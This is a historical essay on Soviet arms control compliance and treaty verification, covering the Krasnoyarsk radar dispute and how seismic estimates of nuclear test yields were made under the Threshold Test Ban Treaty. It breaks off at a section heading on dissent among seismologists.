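# Soviet arms control violations: what came to light as the Cold War ended, and what it teaches about verifying treaties

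## What the Soviet Union had agreed to and how compliance was judged

During the Cold War the Soviet Union joined agreements that banned or capped nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Some American officials doubted through the 1970s that it was keeping all of them, and in January 1984 President Ronald Reagan publicly told Congress that it was breaking several. The Soviet government insisted that it was complying fully. Outsiders had little chance of settling the dispute, because most of the evidence was either secret American intelligence or at Soviet sites they could not enter.

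From 1989, Soviet ministers made admissions, scientists defected, and some documents eventually became public. Some of Washington's accusations turned out to be right and others wrong, and one violation, a hidden biological weapons program, was much larger than Washington had alleged. Understanding these cases requires knowing how the Soviet commitments were worded and how the United States judged compliance with them.

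### The agreements

| Agreement | Date | Central duty | Means of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | 1925 | No first use in war of poison gas or bacteriological weapons | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | 1972, in force 1975 | No development, production, stockpiling or transfer of biological agents or toxins, except small quantities for peaceful purposes | None; a state could complain to the UN Security Council |
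| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | No missile defense of the national territory; early-warning radars only on the country's edge, facing outward | Each side's own remote monitoring |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974, in force only in 1990 | No underground weapon test above 150 kilotons, from March 31, 1976 | Each side's own remote monitoring, at first |
| SALT II | 1979, never in force | Caps on missile launchers and bombers; one new type of light intercontinental missile | Each side's own remote monitoring |
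| Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987, in force 1988 | Elimination of all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Remote monitoring, declarations and on-site inspection |

The American charges also covered two other agreements. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade underground nuclear tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the tester's borders. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 committed its signatories to giving notice of military maneuvers by more than 25,000 troops.

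Some of these duties depend on purpose, which cannot be photographed. The BWC allows small quantities of an agent for protective or other peaceful work, and a fermenter that grows a vaccine strain can also grow a weapon strain. Such equipment is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, so possession alone does not show intent. The ABM Treaty's limits on radars also depended on purpose. On the American reading, which Reagan (1987) set out for Congress in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a large phased-array radar (one that steers its beam electronically) could stand anywhere and face any way if its job was to track objects in space or to check treaty compliance. Under the test ban, the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because nobody could estimate yields exactly.

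### Watching from outside

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Under the nuclear treaties of the 1970s it rested on "national technical means", a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites, seismometers and radio interception. The negotiators deliberately left the phrase undefined. Allan Krass, in a 1985 study for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, gives the usual American explanation, that the Soviet Union would not recognize US intelligence activities in third countries as legitimate and the United States would not accept a definition that excluded them. Leaving the phrase undefined also avoided a long negotiation and let each side add new sensors as they were developed. *The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank critical of the treaties, lists what experts took the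 phrase to cover: satellites with photographic and infra-red sensors, radars on land, ships and aircraft, and satellites that collect electronic signals.

The negotiators based the limits on what these instruments could detect. SALT I, the 1972 agreement on offensive missiles, capped launchers rather than missiles or warheads, which the Congressional Research Service (1982) attributed partly to what the two sides could monitor. Satellites could photograph a silo but not a spare missile stored in a shed. SALT II went further, with counting rules and planned visible differences between weapons. It also banned deliberate concealment, including encrypting a test missile's radio signals (its telemetry) wherever that impeded verification. A more critical study, released in 2025 by the NRO, the US spy-satellite agency, reports that the agreements of 1972 and 1974 left the process of verification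 unspecified, and that the methods their makers thought adequate drew largely on experience from the late 1960s.

None of this could show what was inside a building. The INF Treaty was the only agreement in the table that included declarations (a party's own statement of the weapons, sites or activities it has) and on-site inspection (visits by foreign or international inspectors under agreed rules) from the start. It also gave the United States a permanent monitoring post at the Votkinsk missile factory.

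Either side could raise concerns about strategic arms with the Standing Consultative Commission, a US-Soviet body in Geneva set up under the ABM Treaty. The commission discussed questions in private but could not issue rulings, so nothing changed unless both sides agreed. Occasionally they did, as in June 1985, when they signed a common understanding about operating air-defense and missile-defense equipment at the same time. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a secret directive that Reagan signed that December, acknowledged that the understanding might prevent further disputes of that kind. More often, the Americans did not get an explanation that satisfied them.

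### Legal duties and political commitments

These texts did not all bind the Soviet Union in the same way. A treaty in force creates a legal duty, while the Helsinki Final Act was a political commitment, a public promise without the force of law. SALT II was first a legal duty and then a political commitment, as the Reagan Library's text of the January 1984 report explains. A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must do nothing to defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", and that legal duty held until 1981, when the United States made clear that it would not ratify. After that, the two governments said only that they would abide by the terms, so the same Soviet encryption that broke a legal duty in 1980 broke a political commitment in 1982.

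The test ban was also unratified, but neither side had disowned it, so both still had a duty not to defeat its object and purpose, which is looser than a duty to keep every clause. The 1984 fact sheet treats a number of tests somewhat above 150 kilotons as a likely violation of a legal obligation, but does not argue that they would defeat the treaty's purpose.

The fact sheet labelled each duty legal or political, but it called a breach of either a "violation". Reagan's covering letter mixed the two in one sentence, listing chemical weapons alongside the inadequate notice of an army exercise. Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official, points out in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020) that later US reports use "compliance" for legal obligations and "adherence" for political ones.

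### The compliance reports and their grades

Reagan set up a senior group on compliance in 1982, and Congress then added a reporting requirement to the Arms Control and Disarmament Act for fiscal 1984. The first compliance report went to Congress on January 23, 1984, and covered seven issues. Two more followed in 1985, and by the time of the second, the law required a report every year in classified and public versions. The public versions left out anything that Washington had not yet raised with Moscow, and they could also use milder language. The public report of March 1987 described the encryption of missile telemetry as "extensive", but the secret directive behind it, *National Security Decision Directive 260* (included in the State Department's historical documents), called it "almost total".

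The US government issued a formal finding on each issue, and the wording showed how strong the finding was. The strongest was a plain "violation". For weaker findings, the first report used "almost certainly" for the radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, "probable" for the SS-16, a missile that SALT II banned outright, and "likely" for the nuclear tests. Later reports added "potential" violations, "ambiguous" situations and evidence "insufficient" to assess compliance. Neither the 1984 fact sheet nor the 1987 report gives a numerical value for any of these terms or indicates whether "probable" is stronger than "likely". In 1984 the administration used both for cases in which it said the evidence was ambiguous and it could not reach a definitive conclusion.

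Some findings are hard to place on any scale of certainty. In 1987 Reagan called the evidence on joint testing of air-defense and missile-defense components insufficient to assess compliance fully. He still judged that the Soviet Union had probably broken the ban, and added that in several cases this "may be highly probable". The summaries could also state a finding more firmly than the fuller text did. The covering letter of 1984 listed the breach of a SALT II rule on missile modernization as a violation, without qualification. According to the fact sheet, there would be a breach if one accepted the Soviet account of what the missile was, and the judgment rested on the one test for which the United States had data.

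The findings also changed from year to year. In his February 1985 letter to Congress (Reagan Library), Reagan changed the finding on the radar from "almost certainly" a violation to a definite one. He also reported, in a rare favorable finding, that the Soviet Union was "currently" in compliance with the SALT I rules on reusing dismantled missile sites. By December the administration was charging that the Soviet Union had violated SALT I by using old missile facilities to support a new missile.

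A grade could result from a tied vote. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, the physicist David Hafemeister recalls the 1987 review of Soviet nuclear testing, when he was the State Department's technical lead on the subject. Three agencies thought a violation probable and three, including his own, did not. Reagan broke the tie by keeping the charge at "likely". Hafemeister believes the aim was to relieve pressure for a complete test ban. His account of the motive deserves some caution because he was on the losing side, but the split helps to explain why "likely" was such a poor measure of confidence.

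In December 1983, before he sent any of these reports, Reagan received a much harsher study of Soviet conduct from 1958 to 1983. It came from the General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a panel of private citizens attached to the government's arms control agency. According to TIME's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, the committee counted 17 "material breaches" of nine treaties and four other commitments, plus ten suspected violations. TIME's *A report on arms infractions* says the committee found breaches of half of the 26 agreements the Soviet Union had joined, which is also thirteen. The list even included Soviet aircraft carriers in the Turkish straits, under a 1936 convention that the United States never signed. Reagan held the study back for ten months, until Congress required its release. In his covering letter of October 1984, also at the Reagan Library, he said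 that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved its methods or conclusions.

The Committee's members were mostly hawks, according to TIME, though Reagan called the panel bipartisan in his letter. They relied heavily on data from David Sullivan, a former CIA analyst who had made a career of documenting alleged Soviet cheating. But the gap between 17 breaches and seven issues was probably also partly due to method. A material breach is a violation serious enough to entitle the other party to suspend or end a treaty. W. R. Harris, who had reviewed the US records for the same quarter-century, explained how he counted such breaches in a letter to the director of the CIA (1986). He included "fraudulent evasions" that defeated a treaty's purpose as well as outright violations. He required only a preponderance of the evidence, as in a contract dispute. He excluded clauses that were procedural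 or limited nothing in practice, which made up about two-thirds of SALT II. By those rules, the Soviet Union had materially breached 55 to 60 percent of its separate duties under the SALT agreements.

State Department officials said at the time that Moscow complied with the "substantial" or "overwhelming" majority of the same provisions. Both statements could be true because Harris had used a different denominator. He also suggested that the annual reports cover apparent compliance as well as noncompliance, because otherwise nobody could learn which kinds of limits the Soviet Union tended to respect.

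### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

The standard at the time was "adequate" verification, meaning that the United States should be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. No serious participant expected to catch every breach. Even a report that the arms control agency sent the Senate in February 1978 to calm critics of SALT conceded that some cheating might go undetected, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*. Krass, in the SIPRI study, connects this standard to the military doctrine of the 1960s and 1970s. Both arsenals were already so large that a marginal change in the balance, including one caused by a small undetected violation, would make no difference.

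The Reagan administration asked instead for "effective" verification, which it intended to be stricter. The White House directive of December 1985 argued that a trivial violation that nobody challenges can become a precedent for a worse one, and that several trivial violations may add up to a significant one. Krass thought the demand rested on a different doctrine, which valued even marginal superiority. In his view, timely detection of significant violations was the only standard that could keep a verification system workable.

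In practice the two standards came to mean nearly the same thing. At the Senate hearings on the INF Treaty, the negotiator Paul Nitze defined "effective" verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant breach in time to deny the other side its benefit, which is almost word for word the "adequate" test. The deputy director of central intelligence reasoned the same way in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. He could not guarantee that the Soviet Union had hidden no missiles. Only inspections anywhere, at any time and without refusal would offer hope of that, and the United States did not want to grant Soviet inspectors the same right on its own soil. But he concluded that the treaty met the standard, because a hidden force that could not test its missiles, train its crews or maintain its bases without detection would have no military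 significance. How "effective" was stricter than "adequate" was not defined until 1992, when Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's formula and added that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

Both versions assume that a program large enough to matter will be large enough to detect. That assumption was reasonable for missiles, but it proved badly wrong for the Soviet biological weapons program.

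### The evidence that appeared from 1989

The first disclosures came while the Soviet Union still existed. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze conceded that the Krasnoyarsk radar was "a clear violation" of the ABM Treaty, in the wording of the 1990 American report that Ford quotes. The same month Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Leningrad institute for Biopreparat, defected to Britain. Biopreparat, set up in 1973, was a nominally civilian organization that hid much of the biological weapons program. Early in 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23 missiles, a type covered by the INF Treaty, and the United States learned for the first time that three Eastern European countries had them. Bush (1991), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, gave Congress an account of those missiles and news of the radar.

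President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the biological program in 1992, after the Soviet collapse. Later that year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States, where he published a memoir in 1999. Pasechnik and Alibek were both insiders, people with direct knowledge of a secret program who disclose it. American scientists also gathered evidence that did not depend on anyone's word. One team measured a Soviet nuclear test at the test site in 1988, and another went to the city of Sverdlovsk in the early 1990s to trace the victims of a 1979 anthrax outbreak.

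The best internal documents come from Vitaly Katayev, a missile engineer who joined the Central Committee's defense industry department in 1974 and served on the interdepartmental group, known as the Five, that did the staff work for arms negotiations. He died in 2001, and the Hoover Institution at Stanford acquired his papers the next year. Its catalog, *Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*, lists 20 boxes, with diaries from 1974 on, draft Central Committee resolutions, instructions to Soviet delegations and extensive material on chemical and biological weapons. Because Katayev prepared and recorded decisions in Moscow, his papers can show what the leadership heard and what it told its diplomats to say. They are much weaker evidence of what happened in the Ministry of Defense's laboratories, and the Russian military's own biological weapons files remain closed.

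## The Krasnoyarsk radar, seen from satellites

The charge about the radar near Krasnoyarsk depended less on anyone's word than the other American charges did. The rule at issue concerned where the radar stood and which way it faced, and a satellite could photograph both because the building was enormous and stood in the open.

### Why the treaty limited where radars could stand

A defense against ballistic missiles needs interceptors and large radars to direct them. A country can store interceptors out of sight, but a large radar takes years to build, so its construction is the earliest sign that a country may be preparing to break out of the ABM Treaty. The difficulty in 1972 was that the United States and the Soviet Union also wanted radars to warn them of an attack. Like the battle-management radars that direct interceptors, warning radars find and track incoming warheads.

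The negotiators dealt with this in Article VI(b), which allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". Nitze and Timbie quoted that text for Secretary of State George Shultz in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* (1988). A radar on the border, facing out, gives the earliest warning of incoming warheads but is badly placed to track them to targets deep inside the country. Shultz called the rule "a sort of insurance policy against ABM breakout" in talks with Eduard Shevardnadze in September 1988, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon adds, in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), that by keeping to such limits each side showed the other that it accepted its own vulnerability.

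Orientation was easy to check because the face of a phased-array radar is built into a wall and never moves. The Daryal, the Soviet type at issue, had a single receiving face that covered a sector of about 110 degrees (Podvig, 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). The exception for space-tracking radars was a weak point because it made compliance depend on a radar's purpose as well as its orientation.

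### What the photographs showed

American analysts first saw the site in satellite photographs in July 1983. Cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed the discovery, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported, and construction was already well advanced. The U.S. National Photographic Interpretation Center's secret study *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), which used the name of a nearby settlement, estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. The site was about 760 kilometers from the nearest border, and its antennas faced northeast across eastern Siberia, on a bearing of 40 degrees.

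An early-warning radar there would break both parts of the rule, so the interpreters still had to show that it was one. They compared it with radars whose purposes they thought they knew. The transmitter matched one at Sary-Shagan in length and height. The receiver, which was unfinished but would apparently reach 86 meters, resembled those at three other new warning radars. The interpreters also compared the backward tilt of the antenna faces.

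| Soviet radars | Purpose, as the interpreters judged it | Tilt of the antenna faces |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk, Pechora, Lyaki, Sary-Shagan | Early warning | 20° |
| Older "Hen House" warning radars | Early warning | 20° |
| "Hen House" satellite-tracking radars | Following satellites | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, in combination |
| "Dog House" and "Cat House", near Moscow | Battle management | 25° |
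| Pushkino, near Moscow | Guiding interceptors | 30° |

A 20-degree tilt let the older warning radars follow warheads from the horizon to about 65 degrees above it. The satellite-tracking radars needed several faces at different angles to cover the whole sky, but Krasnoyarsk had only one receiving face. Its tilt alone would not have ruled out battle management, since the tilt of the Moscow radars differed by only five degrees. But its buildings closely resembled those of known warning radars, and the direction it faced filled a gap in Soviet warning coverage.

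The Soviet government said that the radar would track objects in space. General Richard Ellis, the American member of the Standing Consultative Commission, asked for a halt to construction, but his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, rejected the charge as groundless. Bill Gertz (1985) published their exchange in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, using a leaked copy of the secret 1984 American report. Starodubov said that the radar would follow manned Soviet spacecraft during flight and landing and help check both sides' conduct in space. Ellis replied that the radar's location and direction would prevent it from observing those spacecraft during launch, entry into orbit or landing, and that it could not contribute meaningfully to checking American compliance.

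The Soviet story was partly true. Any Daryal radar would have tracked satellites as a secondary task, and the Soviet plan of 1972 had assigned that task to the whole warning network. But Podvig found that the government approved the Krasnoyarsk radar in September 1979 as part of the next stage of that network, along with two others of the same model. He concludes that officials hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by calling it a space-surveillance radar.

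In March 1984, the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) called the dispute a question of interpreting intent. That position became harder to hold. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) noted that in April 1987 a defense magazine printed a commercial satellite photograph that appeared to support the American charge. People without access to secret intelligence could now look for themselves. Prominent supporters of arms control, including Gerard Smith, the treaty's chief American negotiator, publicly rejected the Soviet explanation.

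### Battle management or early warning

The radar's purpose remained unsettled even among those who agreed that it broke the treaty. The more alarming theory was that it would direct interceptors in a nationwide missile defense, an American charge that extended beyond this one radar. Twenty senators argued for this theory in a letter to Reagan. Colin Powell attached the letter to a July 1988 paper for the president, *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*. The senators estimated that the radar was about ten times as powerful as each radar the United States had once planned for its own nationwide defense, and noted that it stood near many Soviet long-range missile bases. They also wrote that the Soviet Union gave up at least six minutes of warning by building it inland.

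The lost minutes were their best argument, since nobody who mainly wants warning gives up six minutes of it without a reason. But the American government was divided. Gertz described the leaked report as ruling out early warning because of the lost time, although in the same report Ellis told Starodubov that the radar filled an obvious gap in Soviet warning coverage. The photo interpreters had judged it a warning radar. The Pentagon's 1987 survey of Soviet forces apparently did too, describing it as a possible final link in the early-warning network, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Give 3 U.S. Lawmakers a Tour of Controversial Radar Site*.

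The radar's physical characteristics also fit early warning better than missile defense. Podvig lists the Daryal type as working at wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 meters, with a receiving face 80 meters across. A radar beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width, so at a range of 1,000 kilometers a Daryal's beam would be about 20 kilometers wide. Pushkino, the Moscow missile-defense radar, had a 16-meter antenna and a wavelength of about a centimeter, which gives a beam about 600 meters wide at the same range. Signal processing can locate a warhead more precisely than the beam's width, and a Daryal could have directed other radars to a target, but it would have been a crude instrument for guiding interceptors.

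### The congressional visit

In September 1987 the Soviet government let a U.S. group of three Democratic congressmen, four staff members and two scientists into the site. They spent about four hours there, took some 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of concrete, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). They found that the construction was shoddy and at least two years from completion. The walls were not reinforced against nuclear blast, which the group thought inconsistent with a missile-defense role.

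The group also announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", because it was not working and so the Soviet Union had not deployed it. This argument was poor. *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, pointed out that the treaty counted radars under construction, and the United States defined "deploy" as placing something at a particular location. The article also noted that the visitors found no antennas or radar equipment inside, and that corrugated metal that would block radar signals covered the receiver. A French satellite photograph from late 1986 had seemed to show a covering that radar waves could pass through. The Soviet hosts said that work was continuing more slowly, but they may have already started taking the radar apart.

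The visit gave outsiders useful evidence about how the radar was built. It could not change the finding of a violation, because the radar's location and the direction its antennas faced both broke the treaty.

### The American radars at Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviet government first answered the American charge by pointing to new American radars in Texas and Georgia, but both stood on the country's edge, as TIME noted, so the comparison was weak. It had a better case against Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in Yorkshire, where the United States was replacing old early-warning radars with phased arrays, because neither place is on the periphery of American territory. According to Military Periscope, the new Fylingdales radar was to have three faces and see in every direction, which is also hard to reconcile with the treaty's word "outward".

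American officials replied that the treaty exempted radars already standing in 1972 and allowed the United States to modernize them. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Radar Race Could Stall Arms Control*, another opinion article, disputed this, arguing that the treaty let the parties modernize missile-defense systems and their "components", and that early-warning radars were not components. The Soviet diplomat Viktor Karpov told Shultz in 1988 that the two sites had five radars when the treaty was signed, none of them phased arrays.

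Judged by the treaty's wording, this was a serious complaint, and it was stronger for Fylingdales, where the new radar would be miles from the old one, than for Thule, where the new radar sat on top of the old building. But neither radar created the danger that the rule was meant to prevent, because both were far from the territory that an American missile defense would have to protect. Kristian Fischer's *The Modernization of the US Radar Installation at Thule, Greenland* (1993) concluded that the new array improved attack warning, would probably be of little use in a future missile defense and did not violate the spirit of the treaty. His prediction about missile defense now looks doubtful, because the US Missile Defense Agency ordered an upgrade of the Thule radar in 2006, after the treaty had ended, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Upgraded Early Warning Radars (UEWR)*.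 The overlap between warning and defense that had worried the negotiators therefore existed in American radars too.

### Offers and linkage

For several years Moscow tried to get something in return for the radar. In October 1985 it offered to stop construction if the United States would stop its own work at Thule and leave Fylingdales as it was. Washington answered that it would not trade two legal radars for an illegal one. In early summer 1987 the Danish press carried an unofficial proposal under which the Soviet Union would limit the radar's electricity supply and periodically admit inspectors to confirm that it could only track satellites. The United States did not respond.

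By then at least one official in Moscow had privately conceded that the Americans were right. In a reference note dated December 24, 1986, Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because its antenna faced into the country. He added that Soviet representatives had repeatedly told the Americans that the radar was for monitoring space, and that the Americans disputed this.

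A memorandum of November 21, 1987, shows the leadership's private position. The National Security Archive, a research institute, published it as *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. Its six signatories included Shevardnadze, the defense minister and the head of the KGB. They suggested offering to suspend work on the radar for more than a year if the United States did the same in Britain and agreed to talks about its radars. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. That promise would have constrained Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his program for a missile defense based partly in space. The signatories dismissed "all other" American accusations under the treaty as untrue, including the one about a nationwide defense, but did not deny the one about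 Krasnoyarsk.

In September 1988 Shevardnadze brought Shultz a new proposal from Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, to turn the radar into an international center for space research. Shevardnadze asked Shultz to imagine that the radar had violated the treaty, and argued that even then it made no sense to destroy a building that scientists could use. Shultz was willing to accept a research center on the site, but not one that kept any part of a large phased-array radar, because the Soviet Union could convert it back. Nitze and Timbie drew up a practical test that required the Soviet Union to remove the warning capability and leave nothing that would shorten the time it needed to build a forbidden radar. That meant destroying both antennas and the buildings that held them.

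The administration's main source of leverage was START, the treaty on strategic arms reductions then under negotiation. According to a briefing paper for President-elect George Bush, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Washington had told Moscow it would conclude no further strategic arms agreement while the violation continued. Reagan's advisers had also argued over whether to call the radar a material breach. Most thought it was one, since the years of construction had already reduced the warning the rule was supposed to provide. But no agency wanted to suspend any part of the ABM Treaty. Opponents of declaring a material breach feared that doing so without acting on it would look weak, and that Congress might respond by passing laws that bound the United States to the treaty and restricted SDI. On January 18, 1989, two days before leaving office, Reagan wrote in his diary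 that there was no time left to change the finding.

### Admission and dismantling

The offers ended in September 1989, when Gorbachev wrote to Bush that the Soviet Union would take the radar down without conditions. On October 23 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had "directly and openly violated" the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth and implied that the military had misled civilian leaders. He also repeated the Soviet complaint about the American radars in Greenland and England.

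Shevardnadze's account of being misled deserves some skepticism. Katayev, on the Central Committee staff, had described the breach in writing almost three years earlier, and Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memorandum. He may not have known the full history of the siting decision, but for nearly two years he had known enough to help bargain over the radar.

Clear evidence of dismantling appeared only in May 1990, when American and Soviet officials confirmed it to the Washington Post. The Los Angeles Times ran the Post's report as *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*. It is less certain when construction stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* gave October 1988, but Powell's July 1988 paper already mentioned a Soviet claim that work had ended and some evidence to support it.

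### Why the radar stood inland

*The Big Five*, a 1995 book by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolai Detinov, who both worked on the Soviet side of the arms talks, gives the fullest Soviet explanation. According to Arms Control Wonk's summary, the planners needed to cover the northeastern approaches. Building at a lawful site such as Norilsk, in the far north, meant working in brutal weather with no infrastructure nearby. Krasnoyarsk was much easier, and they could publicly say the radar was for space tracking. After a long internal debate, Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff made the decision, and "the economic rationale proved the determining factor".

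If this is right, the planners deliberately broke the treaty. They knew of a lawful site, rejected it and had an excuse available. Shevardnadze's 1989 statement that the station had been built "at the wrong place" made the breach sound more accidental than it was.

Savel'yev and Detinov published their account about sixteen years after the decision, and former Soviet officials had reason to attribute it to saving money rather than to aggression. But other evidence fits their account. Katayev wrote in an internal note that the antenna faced inward to cover the northeastern direction of missile attack, which is a task for an early-warning radar. He may have been repeating what the military told him, but the radar's design also suggests a warning role. Some Americans had also suspected that cost mattered. In 1985 an administration specialist told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet Union could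 have complied "at somewhat higher cost", though he took this to mean that the treaty mattered little in Moscow. According to the newspaper's 1987 editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, two smaller stations elsewhere could have done the work legally.

Podvig's work also suggests an answer to the senators' point about the six minutes. Among American missiles, only those on Trident submarines in the Pacific could exploit the northeastern gap, and he judged that they could not destroy the protected targets a disarming first strike would have to hit. Late warning from that direction so mattered less to Soviet planners than late warning from elsewhere would have. Russia still wanted the coverage decades later. In 2017, long after the ABM Treaty had ended, it was testing a new early-warning radar in the same district, according to *Plugging the Air Defense 'Gorbachev Gap'* (2017) from the state outlet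 Sputnik News.

Early warning at lower cost is therefore the better explanation, although the General Staff may also have liked a powerful radar near its missile bases. The radar had no nationwide defense to manage. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* shows from Katayev's papers that even the large missile-defense program Moscow approved in July 1985 was research, with no commitment to deploy.

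Satellite photographs had established the breach within months of the radar's discovery, because the negotiators had written a rule that could be checked from photographs. The photographs could not show why Ustinov chose the site. A radar put inland to save money could look much the same from orbit as one put there to run a missile defense, and it took Soviet testimony and internal papers to make a convincing case that saving money was the reason.

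## Underground test yields, measured by seismometers

American analysts could see the Krasnoyarsk radar in satellite photographs, but they had to infer the yield of a Soviet nuclear test from vibrations that seismometers picked up thousands of kilometers away. The charge that the Soviet Union had broken the Threshold Test Ban Treaty therefore depended on the formula for converting those vibrations into a yield, and mostly on one term whose value seismologists and officials disputed for years.

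### The 150-kiloton limit

The treaty that the two countries signed on July 3, 1974, set a limit of 150 kilotons. A kiloton is a trillion calories, roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974 76* (2007) reports a later explanation of the limit by Bill Hyland, Henry Kissinger's former deputy on the National Security Council. According to Hyland, the American military wanted 600 kilotons, which Kissinger thought too high. Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on 200. Kissinger then decided that this was also a little high, and President Richard Nixon insisted on 150 when he met the Soviet leaders in the Kremlin.

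A protocol required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of two calibration tests for each distinct testing area. These data would have made yield estimates much more accurate, but the exchange would begin only after ratification. The Senate withheld its consent, partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, noted this circularity. It added that many experts put little value on Soviet calibration yields that no outsider could check.

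### From a seismogram to a yield

American estimates relied mainly on P waves, the compression waves that pass through the Earth's mantle and arrive first. An analyst measures the largest swing in the first few seconds of the wave, divides it by the wave's period, takes the logarithm and adds a correction for distance. The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude, *m*. For explosions in similar geology, magnitude rises with the yield *Y*, in kilotons, along a straight line:

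*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

Analysts find *a* and *b* from explosions whose yields they already know. The United States knew the yields of its own tests and of some French tests in the Sahara, but of very few Soviet ones. It therefore estimated yields in Kazakhstan using *a* and *b* from Nevada, with a correction for the difference between the sites.

The correction matters because Nevada is geologically young. The rock deep beneath it is unusually hot, possibly partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, is on old, cold, solid rock that absorbs less of it. An explosion there therefore produces a larger signal than one of the same yield in Nevada. Seismologists call this difference in magnitude the bias.

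*Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) gives figures for the size of this effect. For southwestern Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk site where the largest tests of the treaty period took place, *a* is 4.483 and *b* is 0.787. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so a 150-kiloton test there has a magnitude of 4.483 + 0.787 × 2.176, or about 6.196. For comparable rock in Nevada, *a* would be lower by the bias of 0.351, or 4.132. An analyst who put the Soviet magnitude into the Nevada formula would calculate log *Y* as (6.196 − 4.132) ÷ 0.787 and estimate the yield of this lawful test at about 420 kilotons, nearly three times the limit.

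By the 1980s the argument was over the size of the correction. On the same slope, a correction that is 0.1 magnitude units too small inflates every yield estimate by about a third, so a test at exactly 150 kilotons appears to be about 200.

Seismologists had good evidence for a large correction, though most of it was indirect. Researchers matched explosions by the size of their surface waves, which largely bypass the hot mantle under Nevada. The P-wave magnitudes of matched explosions were 0.3 to 0.4 lower in Nevada than at the Soviet sites. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity also pointed to hot rock under the western United States.

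Even with the right correction for bias, individual estimates scatter. Officials commonly quoted a "factor of two" uncertainty, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. About half would be above the limit. This scatter was of little use to a cheater, who could not know in advance whether an estimate would be too high or too low and risked an unmistakable reading with every oversized test. An error in the bias correction is worse because it shifts every estimate in the same direction. Too small a correction would have made lawful Soviet tests look like violations, though it would not have hidden real ones.

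### The case for a "likely violation"

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the concern that Soviet tests had exceeded the limit rested on two arguments. Several tests at Shagan River had much larger P-wave magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. The largest explosions at the site had also grown markedly about two years after the treaty was signed, which suggested to some people that the Soviet Union had first tested up to the limit and then exceeded it.

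Critics of the treaty linked this growth to a change in American methods. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the United States had halved its estimates of Soviet yields, and that within a year the Soviet Union had nearly doubled the size of its tests. The paper also accused the Carter administration of withholding facts when newspapers reported estimates well above 150 kilotons.

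The timing was suspicious, but the argument works only if the earlier tests were already at the limit, and they probably were not. In the recalculated yields that Sykes published in 1991, no test at Shagan River exceeded 120 kilotons between July 1973 and June 1979. The later growth therefore brought tests there from well below 150 kilotons to about that level. Yields may have grown simply because the Soviet Union moved its larger tests to Shagan River from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site.

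### The dissent among seismologists

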